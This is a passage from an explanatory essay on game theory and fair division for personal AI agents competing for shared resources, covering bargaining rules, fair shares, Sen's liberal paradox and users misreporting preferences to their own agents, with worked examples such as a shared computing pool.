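The one-bit rule could also be less random. Suppose each agent in the pool starts at zero and adds an hour whenever its user doesn't have enough. Ben's agent stops at three and Ana's at six, every time. If Ben required five, the same agents would push each other up to ten, and Ana would get only five hours. The method also relies on both agents starting low, though an agent that started at ten would do no worse for its own user.

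Perlaza and colleagues suggest another fix, in which a satisfied agent changes its action if others have gone unsatisfied for a long time. The agent would need more than one bit of information to notice this, and a loyal agent would risk its own user's requirement to help meet a stranger's. White and colleagues prefer a method called regret matching, in which agents favour actions that would have served them better in the past. It almost always reaches a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, but some of these equilibria, such as ten and ten, leave one user without enough.

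### Settling for nearly the best response

The economist Herbert Simon gave "satisficing" its modern meaning of choosing something good enough instead of looking for the best. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) defines "good enough" by rank. In a satisficing equilibrium, each agent *i* plays one of its top *kᵢ* actions given what the others are doing. If every *kᵢ* is 1, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

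Relaxing the requirements slightly can make a large difference. In the suitcase game, if both agents claim £100, either could do better only by switching to £99. Two agents that accept a second-best response can therefore both stay at £100. They can also stay at any other matching claim, including £1, so accepting second-best responses makes the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Pradelski and Tarbush point out that people in experiments on this kind of game tend to choose high numbers.

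They also prove a guarantee for every game, however badly the agents' interests clash. If there are *n* agents with *m* actions each, some outcome has every agent playing one of its top

*m* − ⌈*m*/*n*⌉ + 1

actions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For two agents with ten actions each, this is the top six. The proof is a matter of counting. There are 100 possible outcomes, and each agent is playing one of its four worst responses in 40 of them. Together the two agents can rule out at most 80, so at least 20 outcomes are left.

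The guarantee weakens quickly as agents are added. When each agent has ten actions, the guarantee excludes only the worst action with five agents, and nothing with ten or more. The formula can't be improved. Whenever there are at least as many agents as actions, Pradelski and Tarbush can construct a game in which every outcome has some agent playing its worst possible response. The guarantee therefore excludes nothing in a market with thousands of agents and a few hundred possible prices.

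The results are much better for typical games. When there are many agents, all but a tiny fraction of games have an outcome in which one agent plays its second-best response and everyone else plays their best, whereas only about 63% have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. But these figures count every possible set of preferences equally. Users who all want the cheapest flight or the same apartment have preferences that are far from random, so it is unclear how well the result applies to them.

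A high rank also doesn't mean that the user has enough. At ten and ten, Ana's agent is playing its best response, but her job still doesn't finish. At the clinic, each agent has only two actions, so even flooding the website together counts as a "top two" outcome.

### Requirements in order of importance

Users often have several requirements, and may know that one matters most without being able to rank the rest. Posetal games allow for this. The name comes from "poset", short for partially ordered set, in which some pairs of items are ranked and others aren't. Each agent judges outcomes by several measures. It prefers outcome A to outcome B if A is better on at least one measure and, for every measure on which A is worse, A is better on a more important one.

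*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) uses these games to steer autonomous ships. International rules require some ships to give way and others to hold their course. The rules put avoiding a collision above both duties, but don't rank the two duties when a ship must give way to one neighbour and hold its course for another. If one route is better for giving way and another for holding course, the ship's agent prefers neither. The ship's owner can add private aims, such as a shorter journey, but these rank below every legal requirement. Agents get no extra credit for exceeding a legal requirement, so they are free to pursue those private aims once they comply.

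Making preferences more specific can remove Nash equilibria from such a game but never add them. A more specific set of preferences keeps every strict preference the agent already had and adds new ones. An agent that had a reason to abandon an outcome still has it, so an outcome that wasn't an equilibrium can't become one. But an agent that had no preference between two actions may now prefer one, and so may abandon an outcome that used to be an equilibrium.

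Lercher and colleagues show how adding preferences reduces the number of equilibria in an encounter between three ships with 41 possible routes each. The legal rules alone allowed 102 equilibria. Adding each ship's preference for a short route to its destination left 17. When one ship ranked giving way above holding course, 11 remained, and when another ship chose the opposite ranking, there were six.

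This is useful for a regulator because no private aim can turn an illegal outcome into an equilibrium. However, "legal" here means that each ship breaks the rules as little as it can, given what the others do. In the equilibrium selected for this encounter, all three ships broke their duty to hold course, because holding course would have meant giving way less well. No ships collided in any of the seven encounters tested, but every ship followed every rule in only two of them.

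The pool example shows that the surviving equilibria can all leave a user short of their requirement. If each agent cares only about how far its user falls short, and requests are in whole hours, there are 15 Nash equilibria. Both users have enough in 11 of them, and Ana falls short in the other four. If the agents also want more hours, but rank this below meeting the requirement, the only equilibrium left is ten hours each. The theorem still holds, but there is no longer an equilibrium in which Ana's job finishes.

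### People usually want more than their minimum

That example illustrates the main objection to satisfaction games. Fasoulakis and colleagues defend aiming for merely good enough results by arguing that some services need only a fixed quality, and that users may not notice small improvements or want to pay for them. This is reasonable for a phone call. But someone who sets a price cap of £200 for a hotel would still rather pay £150, and would be annoyed with an agent that stopped searching once it found a room for £199. The user could lower the cap to £150, but stricter requirements are less likely to be compatible with everyone else's.

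The usual reply is to treat the requirement as a constraint in a game where each agent maximises its payoff. Each agent first discards the actions that would leave its user without enough, then picks the best of those that remain. A combination of actions in which every agent has done this is a generalised Nash equilibrium. In symbols, *aᵢ* must belong to *fᵢ*(*a₋ᵢ*), as before, and must also give agent *i* the highest payoff of any action in that set. Every generalised Nash equilibrium is therefore a satisfaction equilibrium, but many satisfaction equilibria don't meet the payoff condition.

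In the pool, ten hours is always the best request for Ben's agent. That leaves Ana's agent with no request that meets her requirement, so no generalised Nash equilibrium exists. Perlaza and colleagues found much the same with their two transmitters. When each tried to maximise its data rate subject to its own requirement, the second transmitted at full power and the first could only switch off. Yet several combinations of power levels would have given both the rate they needed.

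The reply works better if each agent's constraint covers both users' requirements. Ben's agent may take as many hours as it can, provided Ana keeps at least six, and Ana's agent may do the same, provided Ben keeps at least three. If requests must be in whole hours, the only equilibrium is for Ana's agent to request ten and Ben's six, which gives Ana 6.25 hours and Ben 3.75. Both users get more than their minimum, and every hour is used. But Ben's agent has to know Ana's requirement, and it could get Ben five hours by ignoring it, so something other than loyalty to Ben has to make the agent respect it.

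## What is each user entitled to when wishes conflict?

Once Ana has the six hours she needs and Ben has his three, one hour remains in the pool, and both want it. Their preferences don't settle who should get it, since either choice is Pareto-optimal and nobody has a common scale for comparing how much the hour matters to each. If Ben needed five hours, the pool couldn't meet even both users' needs. To resolve either conflict, the agents or the pool's operator need to know what each user is entitled to, not just what each wants.

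### Splitting the gain from an agreement

The mathematician John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, also worked on this problem. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. His model contains the payoffs that each possible agreement would bring them, and a fallback outcome, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. He set four conditions, or axioms, for the agreement they should expect. In the modern form given by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they are:

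1. Pareto optimality: no other agreement would be a Pareto improvement.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people get the same.
3. Scale invariance: multiplying all of one person's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
4. Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreement they would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

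Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. If an agreement gives Ana *x* and Ben *y*, and their fallback payoffs are *p* and *q*, the rule picks the agreement that is at least as good as the fallback for both and maximises

(*x* − *p*) × (*y* − *q*)

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs, as scale invariance allows, so that the fallback is zero for both people and the agreement with the largest product gives each of them 1. No available agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the (1, 1) agreement would have a larger product. The available agreements therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which payoffs add up to at most 2. Pareto optimality and symmetry make (1, 1) the choice from the larger set, and contraction independence makes it the choice from the original set too.

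In the computing pool, suppose both users value every hour equally and neither gets anything without an agreement. The product is *x* × (10 − *x*), which is largest when each user gets five hours. If Ana is guaranteed four hours and Ben none, the product becomes (*x* − 4) × (10 − *x*), and the best split is seven hours for Ana and three for Ben. Each user gets their fallback plus half of whatever remains, so Ana ends up with

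5 + (*p* − *q*)/2

hours. She gets the six she needs if her guarantee exceeds Ben's by at least two hours.

Scale invariance protects users from agents that multiply their own user's payoffs by a constant. When agents maximise their average payoff, an agent that multiplies Ana's payoffs by five can win her the whole pool. Under Nash's rule, the same exaggeration multiplies every product by five and leaves the split unchanged. The rule also doesn't require users' gains to be numerically equal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions such as a book, a pen and a knife. Under the rule, Bill gives up four things for three of Jack's, so Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Since each person's units are arbitrary, this doesn't show that Bill did better.

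Kıbrıs writes that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will do, as Nash intended, or as a recommendation that an arbitrator might make. The prediction has some support from a game in which two players take turns proposing a split until one accepts. As both players become more patient, the split they agree on approaches Nash's, so two agents might reach it without an arbitrator.

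Whether users should welcome this depends on how the fallback is set. Under the pool's existing rules, it is five hours each, which leaves nothing to bargain about if both users value every hour. Nash also assumes that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent, which isn't true in a shared deployment. If Ben's agent can credibly threaten to reduce Ana's fallback by two hours, Ben gains an hour in the bargain, so a guarantee protects Ana only if other users' agents can't take it away.

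The assumption that both agents bargain equally well is just as important. A weighted version of the rule, which drops the symmetry axiom, gives Ana a fraction *w* of the gain instead of half. If her agent is the weaker bargainer and *w* is 0.3, she gets only three hours when both fallbacks are zero. With her guarantee of four hours, she gets 5.8. Only a guarantee of six hours would ensure that her job finishes however badly her agent bargains.

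### A rival to Nash's rule

The most disputed axiom is contraction independence, which says that removing options that wouldn't have been chosen shouldn't change the outcome. Suppose Ben has no use for more than five hours. With both fallbacks at zero, Nash's rule still divides the pool equally, so Ben gets everything he could use while Ana gets half of what she could use. Ben's limit doesn't change the division because it only removes options in which he benefited from more than five hours, and those wouldn't have been chosen anyway.

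Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives both users the same fraction of the largest gain each could have hoped for. Ana could have gained ten hours and Ben five, so each gets two-thirds, or 6.67 hours for Ana and 3.33 for Ben. This split happens to meet both requirements, although they play no part in the rule.

Kalai and Smorodinsky keep Nash's other three axioms but replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom says that a user shouldn't end up worse off when new options appear, provided the other user's best possible score hasn't changed. Nash's rule can break this condition. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are choosing a hotel for a trip the two are taking together, and each user scores hotels from 0 to 100. One hotel scores 100 for Ana and 0 for Ben, another scores 0 for Ana and 100 for Ben,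 and a compromise scores 75 for both. If the agents don't agree, Ana and Ben stay at home, which scores 0 for both. Under Nash's rule, the agents choose the compromise. Then another hotel becomes available that scores 100 for Ana and 70 for Ben. Under Nash's rule, the agents switch to it, and Ben loses five points even though there are more options and Ana's best possible score is still 100. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the agents would draw lots, with a 77% chance of the new hotel and a 23% chance of Ben's favourite, giving each user an expected score of about 77.

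Their rule has its own weakness. Ben's share depends on how many hours he could use, so his agent could raise it from 3.33 hours to five by persuading everyone that he could use all ten.

Both rules also give less to the more cautious person. Suppose Ana's payoff is the square root of her hours, so that she would be as happy with 2.5 hours for certain as with a coin toss between all ten hours and none, while Ben cares only about the average number of hours he gets. Nash's rule then gives Ana 3.33 of the ten hours, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her 3.82. This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who is more afraid of leaving with nothing will accept less, but it is hard to defend as a recommendation, since the people who would be hurt most by losing are often the most cautious.

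A deeper objection is that these rules depend only on payoffs. Two disputes with the same payoffs get the same answer, even if one is about spare computing time and the other is about whether Ana must reveal a medical appointment. Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have often attacked this. If Ana owns some of the hours, or paid for them, that can affect the answer only through the fallback.

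### Fair shares of things that can't be split

Hours are easy to divide, but agents often compete for things that aren't, such as apartments, appointments or particular dates. If two users have equal claims to one apartment, they can't each take half. Economists therefore look for a weaker guarantee that still reflects the size of each user's claim.

When users have equal claims, a common standard is the maximin share. This is the most a user could guarantee themselves if they divided the items into as many bundles as there are users and received the bundle they liked least. *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) points out that this standard doesn't suit unequal claims. If one user is entitled to 90% of ten identical items and another to 10%, dividing them into two bundles would guarantee the first user only five.

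Babaioff and colleagues instead propose the AnyPrice share, which treats a user's entitlement as a budget. An adversary sets prices for the items, which must add up to 1, so that the best bundle the user can afford is worth as little as possible to them. The value of that bundle is the user's AnyPrice share.

Suppose Ana paid two-fifths of the cost of a holiday flat and Ben paid the rest. Five weekends are available, worth 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 to Ana. Her AnyPrice share is 2, which one can check from both directions:

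- If the best weekend costs no more than 2/5, she can buy it. If it costs more, the three weekends worth 1 cost less than 3/5 together, so she can afford the two cheapest of them. Either way she gets at least 2.
- If each weekend costs a fifth of its value to her, a budget of 2/5 buys exactly 2, so the share can't be higher.

An older standard lets her divide the weekends into bundles but not respond to prices, and would entitle her to only 1. If Ben values the weekends as she does, giving her the best one and Ben the other four meets her share and gives him 3, three-fifths of the total value.

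Babaioff and colleagues prove that two users can always get their full AnyPrice shares if the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values. With three or more users this is sometimes impossible, even when their entitlements are equal. But there is always an allocation that gives every user at least three-fifths of their share, and a user with an entitlement *b* above one-third is guaranteed the larger fraction 1/(2 − *b*).

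Agents can reach this guarantee through a bidding game. Each agent starts with a budget equal to its user's entitlement. In each round, the highest bidder takes as many of the remaining items as it wants and can afford, paying its bid for each one. An agent that follows the right strategy secures the guaranteed fraction for its user no matter how the others bid. This suits personal agents because Ana wouldn't have to trust Ben's agent or know what Ben wants, though her agent would still need to know how much she values each item.

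Users may also disagree about how to define a fair share. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) considers every definition that can always be satisfied for all users at once. Whichever of these definitions each user chooses, some allocation gives everyone at least half of the share set by their own definition. When entitlements are unequal, no single definition that can always be satisfied guarantees a larger fraction.

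In very large groups, every user can get their full share if some of the total entitlement is left unassigned. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) proves that every user can get their exact AnyPrice share if the entitlements add up to less than 100% and each is small enough. The operator can still hand out all the items, because an extra item never makes anyone worse off. However, if the entitlements add up to 90%, the proof needs each of them to be below about one in 900,000. Some limit on the size of each entitlement is unavoidable, though the true limit may be far less strict. The guarantee can therefore cover a market with millions of users, but not yet a dozen colleagues whose agents share a set of meeting rooms.

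### When a right conflicts with what everyone prefers

A fair share entitles Ana to a certain amount of value but not to any particular thing. Other entitlements are about who decides. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen gives the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Society should leave this to you, even if most people have a preference about it. Sen showed that even a very small right of this kind can conflict with Pareto optimality.

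His theorem concerns any procedure that ranks outcomes for a group on the basis of its members' preferences. It has three premises:

1. The procedure works whatever the members' preferences are.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the procedure ranks it higher.
3. At least two people each have some private matter to decide. For each of them there is at least one pair of outcomes, differing only in that matter, which the procedure ranks as that person does.

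Sen proved that no procedure can satisfy all three without sometimes ranking outcomes in a circle. His example, also described on Econlib, involves Mr Prude, Mr Lewd and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
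|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude is entitled to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd is entitled to make the same choice for himself, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". Every outcome therefore ranks below another, and the procedure has no best outcome to choose.

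The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights, and that a sensible person would do so when using a right would backfire. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd has the right to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right and reads the book. No one's rights then rule out this outcome, and no other outcome is better for both men.

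Two loyal personal agents might well negotiate this deal, with Prude promising to read the book and Lewd promising to leave it alone. But Prude may not want to give up a right just because he would benefit. Someone would also have to check that he read the book, which would intrude on the private affairs the right was meant to protect.

Sen preferred to limit the second premise. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes a version in which a liberal person asks the group to count only the preferences of theirs that are compatible with other people's choices about their own affairs. If Prude is liberal in this sense, his wish to keep the book from Lewd no longer counts, so the unanimous preference disappears and Lewd reads the book. An agent could apply the same test by pursuing what its user wants for themselves and ignoring what the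 user wants strangers to do in private. Users with strong views about strangers would not find such an agent fully loyal.

Other philosophers and economists, starting with Robert Nozick, objected to how Sen describes rights. In their view, a right permits a person to take certain actions, rather than forcing society to rank outcomes in a certain way, and the outcome is whatever results from everyone's actions. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, each has the right to read it or not. Suppose that, whatever the other does, Prude would rather not read it and Lewd would rather read it. Then Lewd reads it, Prude doesn't, and both have fully exercised their rights.

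This seems a more natural account of rights, and it is easier to build into software, because an operator can more easily control which actions an agent may take than rank every possible outcome. But the conflict remains, because both men would still have preferred Prude to be the only reader, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Gotoh and colleagues note that several versions of Sen's result still hold when rights are permitted actions. Yoshihara (2005) argues that respecting rights and achieving Pareto optimality are generally compatible, because some sets of permitted actions satisfy plausible liberal criteria and also have Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. That helps only if someone chooses the permitted actions with this aim in mind.

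Sen replied that these critics still had to explain which actions to permit. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two examples. Almost everyone agrees that people may choose the colour of their own shirt. But a smoker's freedom to smoke in a shared space conflicts with another person's claim to clean air, and neither is obviously a private matter. For personal agents, keeping the reason for a busy Thursday private is like choosing a shirt, while flooding a clinic's website is more like smoking in a shared space.

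Gotoh and colleagues suggest that people could choose the rules first. Each person would rank outcomes together with the rules that led to them, so they could prefer a slightly worse outcome under rules they consider fair. They identify conditions under which a group can combine these rankings to choose rules that leave every purely personal matter to the person concerned. Getting millions of users to rank rules for their agents would probably be hard, but the employees of one company could do it for their shared calendar.

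### Equal money for every agent

An operator could give every user equal means to bid for resources, instead of deciding who is entitled to each one. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving users equal sums of a virtual currency, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. They base this on a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people on an island each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on it. The auction is fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning nobody would rather have another person's purchases than their own. Tomašev and colleagues also include unspent currency in this comparison.

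Equal money doesn't help Ana in a single auction for the pool. If each agent has 100 credits that are useless afterwards, each spends all of them and gets five hours. But suppose the pool has ten hours this week and ten next week. Ana needs six hours this week and three next week, and Ben needs three and then six. At ten credits an hour, Ana's agent can spend its 100 credits on six hours and then four, and Ben's can buy four and then six. Each user gets one hour more than they need, neither would gain by swapping, and nobody has to compare Ana's needs with Ben's to reach this result.

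When things can't be divided, the envy test may be impossible to pass. If both users want the same apartment and have no other use for their credits, the one who doesn't get it will envy the one who does, whatever the price.

The proposal also depends on whether equal money offsets unequal agents. Tomašev and colleagues hope equal money would reduce the advantage of having a better agent, but they concede that more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of what they buy. In the two-week example, suppose Ana's agent bids too eagerly and pushes this week's price up to 15 credits an hour. It buys six hours and has ten credits left, while Ben's agent buys four hours and has 40 left. Next week, only 50 credits are left to spend on ten hours, so the price falls to five. Ana gets two hours, one fewer than she needs, and Ben gets eight. Ben ends up with 12 of the 20 hours, although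 both users started with the same number of credits.

Giving users equal money therefore doesn't fully make up for differences between their agents, and experiments have found that users with weaker agents get worse deals. An operator could reduce this disadvantage by using an auction like Babaioff and colleagues' bidding game, where a published strategy guarantees a minimum to any agent able to follow it, however skilled its rivals are. But that minimum might still be too low for Ana's job.

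People who don't have an agent, or don't want one in the market, would need some other protection, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Equality may also be the wrong starting point. If Ana paid for more of the pool than Ben did, she could reasonably expect a larger budget. She might also have a claim to one if she needed more hours because of a disability. Dworkin added an imaginary insurance market because the equal auction alone doesn't compensate for such disadvantages.

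### Are clear entitlements and cheap bargaining enough?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if entitlements are clear and bargaining takes no time, money or effort, people will trade until resources reach those who value them most, whoever held the entitlements at first. He stressed that bargaining usually does take time, money and effort, but personal agents could greatly reduce the amount needed.

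Suppose an hour is worth £1 to Ana and £3 to Ben, they can pay each other, and their agents split any gain from trade equally, as Nash's rule would.

| Who is entitled to the hours at first | Who uses them | Ana's final benefit | Ben's final benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has all ten | Ben | £20 | £10 |
| Five each | Ben | £10 | £20 |
| Ben has all ten | Ben | £0 | £30 |

Ben uses all ten hours in every case, and the total benefit is always £30, so Coase's argument holds in this respect. But Ana's benefit ranges from nothing to £20, depending entirely on what she was entitled to at the start. Easier bargaining makes the users more likely to reach one of these outcomes, but it doesn't determine which one.

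The table also assumes that Ana is willing to sell. If finishing her job is a genuine requirement, her agent may not sell the hours the job needs at any price. Ben then can't use all ten hours unless Ana never had enough to finish. Ben might also outbid Ana only because he is richer.

Easy bargaining may not even be enough for an efficient result. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, reports a recent economic finding that AI can make it easier to learn preferences, enforce contracts and verify identities without guaranteeing better equilibria. Perrier also adapts the First Welfare Theorem, which gives conditions for a competitive market to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, to an economy with AI agents. One added condition is that the costs a user faces must reflect any harm their agent does by departing from the user's interests. The theorem also takes the assignment of rights as given,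 so it can't be used to decide who should have them.

Many entitlements will go to whoever asks first. Suppose a city lets agents reserve any number of tennis court slots for free and resell them. The fastest agent can take every weekend slot and sell them all. If bargaining is easy, the courts still go to the players who will pay the most, as Coase's argument implies, but those players now pay the fastest agent's user for courts the city meant to give them for free.

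## Does it pay users to tell their own agents the truth?

Users do not always benefit from telling their own agents the truth. Any rule that divides resources by need or preference depends on information about users, and a personal agent can pass on only what its user has told it. A user who would gain from a false claim therefore has a reason to mislead their own agent, even a perfectly loyal one.

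Suppose the computing pool gets a new rule. Each agent states the minimum number of hours its user needs. If the two minimums fit within the ten hours, the software grants both and splits the rest equally. Otherwise, neither user gets any hours. When Ana says six and Ben says three, one hour is left over, so Ana gets 6.5 hours and Ben gets 3.5. But if Ben tells his agent he needs four, he gets four and Ana gets six.

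If Ana's claim *a* and Ben's claim *b* add up to ten hours or less, Ben gets 5 + (*b* − *a*)/2 hours, so each extra hour he claims gets him another half hour. Ana has the same incentive, and could get seven hours by claiming seven if Ben were truthful. But if she claims seven and Ben claims four, both get nothing. Any two claims that add up to exactly ten are an equilibrium, including five each, which gives Ana less than she needs. The truthful claims of six and three are not an equilibrium, because either user could gain by claiming up to an hour more.

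### A game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat the choice of what to tell one's agent as a game between users. Each user's only move is to tell their own agent something about themselves, such as what a product costs them to make. The agents then play another game against one another many times, learning as they go. Each user's payoff is their average result over all the rounds, measured by their true preferences.

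The agents learn by minimising regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it could have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, given what the others did, and what it actually earned:

regret = payoff from the best fixed action in hindsight − actual payoff

If an agent earned £80 over 100 rounds and the best fixed action would have earned £90, its regret is £10, or 10p a round. A regret-minimising agent brings its regret per round towards zero as the rounds go on.

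Low regret may not be enough for a user, because regret is calculated with the other agents' moves held fixed, and those agents are learning too. What Ana tells her agent changes how it plays, which changes what Ben's agent learns to do. Kolumbus and Nisan call a game manipulation-free if it is a Nash equilibrium for all users to tell their agents the truth.

Their example of two competing firms isn't manipulation-free. The firms sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to make. If the agents make *q*₁ and *q*₂, the price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Each unit really costs either firm 1/2, but the agents know only the costs that the firms report, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Given the other agent's output, firm 1's agent does best by making (1 − *x*₁ − *q*₂)/2. When both agents respond in this way, firm 1's output is

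*q*₁ = (1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁)/3

and firm 2's follows the same formula with the reports swapped. Regret-minimising agents approach these outputs on average.

| Firm 1 reports | Firm 2 reports | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 (0.028) | 1/36 (0.028) |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 (0.031) | 1/64 (0.016) |
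| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 (0.020) | 1/50 (0.020) |

If firm 1 claims that a unit costs only 3/8, its agent makes more. This pushes the price down, and firm 2's agent learns to make less. Firm 1 gains only because of that cut in output. If firm 2's agent had kept making 1/6, firm 1's profit would have fallen to 1/48. Firm 1's own agent would not have found this strategy, because it looks for the best response to its rival's output and doesn't account for how that output might change.

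Firm 2 can do the same. A firm's best report is (2 − *x*)/4 when its rival reports *x*, which gives 3/8 against an honest rival and 2/5 when both firms lie and each gives its best report against the other's. In the second case, each firm earns 1/50, or 28% less than if both had been honest. The firms are in much the same position as the users in a prisoner's dilemma, although here their customers benefit from the lower price.

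Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is an equilibrium between two firms of this kind only if at least one of them would produce nothing anyway, or if both have no costs and so can't claim lower ones. Lying doesn't always hurt both firms, because a firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes report a cost so low that the rival's agent stops producing, and then earn more than if both had been honest.

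### A lie that helps both users

In other games, both users can gain from a lie. Suppose Ana sells handmade furniture to Ben. Each month, her agent schedules either careful or quick work, and Ben's agent places either a small or a large order. This game has the same structure as one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
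| **Careful work** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Quick work** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Quick work is a dominant strategy for Ana's agent, meaning it is best whatever Ben's agent does. If both users are honest, her agent learns to schedule quick work every month, his learns to place small orders, and each user gets 2.

Now suppose Ana tells her agent that careful work on a small order is worth 5 to her instead of 1. With these payoffs, quick work is no longer dominant for her agent. On average, her agent chooses careful work half the time and Ben's agent chooses large orders three-quarters of the time. By their true preferences, Ana gets 3 and Ben gets 2.5, so her lie helps them both. If Ben also exaggerates how much he likes small orders with careful work, the agents can get very close to careful work and large orders every month, which gives Ana 3 and Ben 4.

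Ana would have liked to promise careful work, because Ben's agent would then have placed large orders. Her lie has the same effect as that promise. Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general version for two-player games in which one user has a dominant strategy. The game isn't manipulation-free if that user would get a different outcome by committing to an action before the other player chose, and can misreport their payoffs freely enough. The user with the dominant strategy gains by lying, which is surprising because their best action doesn't depend on what the other player does.

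In some games, the two users' lies cancel out instead. In games similar to matching pennies, where one player wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ, either user can often gain by lying if the other is honest. But Kolumbus and Nisan show that when both lie as well as they can, each gets exactly what they would have had if both had been honest.

### Hiring someone who wants something else

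Economists found the same logic in companies decades earlier and call it strategic delegation. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, observed that people may like the results better when an agent with different preferences decides for them than when they decide for themselves.

In his example, a rival is considering entering a market that one firm has to itself. The rival would profit from entering only if the existing firm didn't start a price war. Once the rival has entered, a price war would cost the existing firm more than sharing the market, so a manager who cares only about profit won't start one. Knowing this, the rival enters. If the firm has hired a manager who is known to enjoy price wars, the rival stays out and the firm makes more money. By Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual alignment, this manager is less loyal than one who cares only about profit,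 but the owners are better off.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyse owners who reward their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue

Costs aren't deducted from revenue, so a manager with these incentives acts as if each unit cost only α times its true cost. For two firms like Kolumbus and Nisan's, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives an equilibrium α of 0.8. The managers then act as if each unit cost 2/5 instead of 1/2, and each produces 1/5. The result is exactly the same when the firms lie to their agents, so giving an honest manager an incentive to sell too much is the same strategic move as giving a loyal agent a false cost.

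The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that if firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities, owners reward managers for keeping sales low. Each manager then charges more, which encourages the other to charge more too. Users who misled their agents in this way could all gain, but their customers would pay higher prices.

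Such incentives influence a rival only if the rival knows or can learn about them. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, and suggest that they would otherwise learn them through repeated dealings. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini show that the resulting prisoner's dilemma can disappear when owners must bargain with managers over their contracts. This result is less helpful for personal agents, since users don't usually have to bargain with software over what to tell it.

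### Rules that make honesty pay

An operator can try to choose rules under which users gain nothing by lying. Economists call this mechanism design. The strongest protection is a strategy-proof rule, under which honesty is each user's best choice whatever the others say.

The second-price auction is the standard example of a system in which people can't gain by lying. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a tennis court is worth £40 to Ana. If the highest rival bid is £30, she pays £30 whether she bids £40 or £100. Bidding above £40 makes a difference only if a rival has bid more than £40, and then she would pay more than the court is worth to her. Bidding below £40 can only cause her to lose a court she could have had for less than £40.

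Strategy-proofness is much less helpful for the computing pool. Suppose both users always want more hours and pay nothing for them. If Ana's claim affected her own share, she would make whichever claim got her the most hours. Under a strategy-proof rule, her share can therefore depend only on Ben's claim, and his only on hers. But if the shares always add up to ten, a claim by Ben that changed Ana's share would also change his own. So a strategy-proof rule that always uses the whole pool cannot depend on the users' claims at all. A fixed split of six and four would meet both requirements, but the operator would have to find it without relying on those claims.

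The revelation principle limits what a designer can gain from anything more complicated than asking users what they want. If some set of rules leads to a certain result when users play an equilibrium, a designer can get the same result by asking users for their private information, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. The designer uses each answer to work out the move that a user with that information would have made under the old rules, and makes it for them. A lie would only lead to a move that the user could have made before and had no reason to choose. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design says that this greatly simplifies the analysis, since designers can search only among honest mechanisms.

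In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders who bid their full value never make a profit. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £300. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. A system that asked for their values and then bid half on their behalf would give the same result, and neither would gain by lying to it.

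### How an agent can undo the rules

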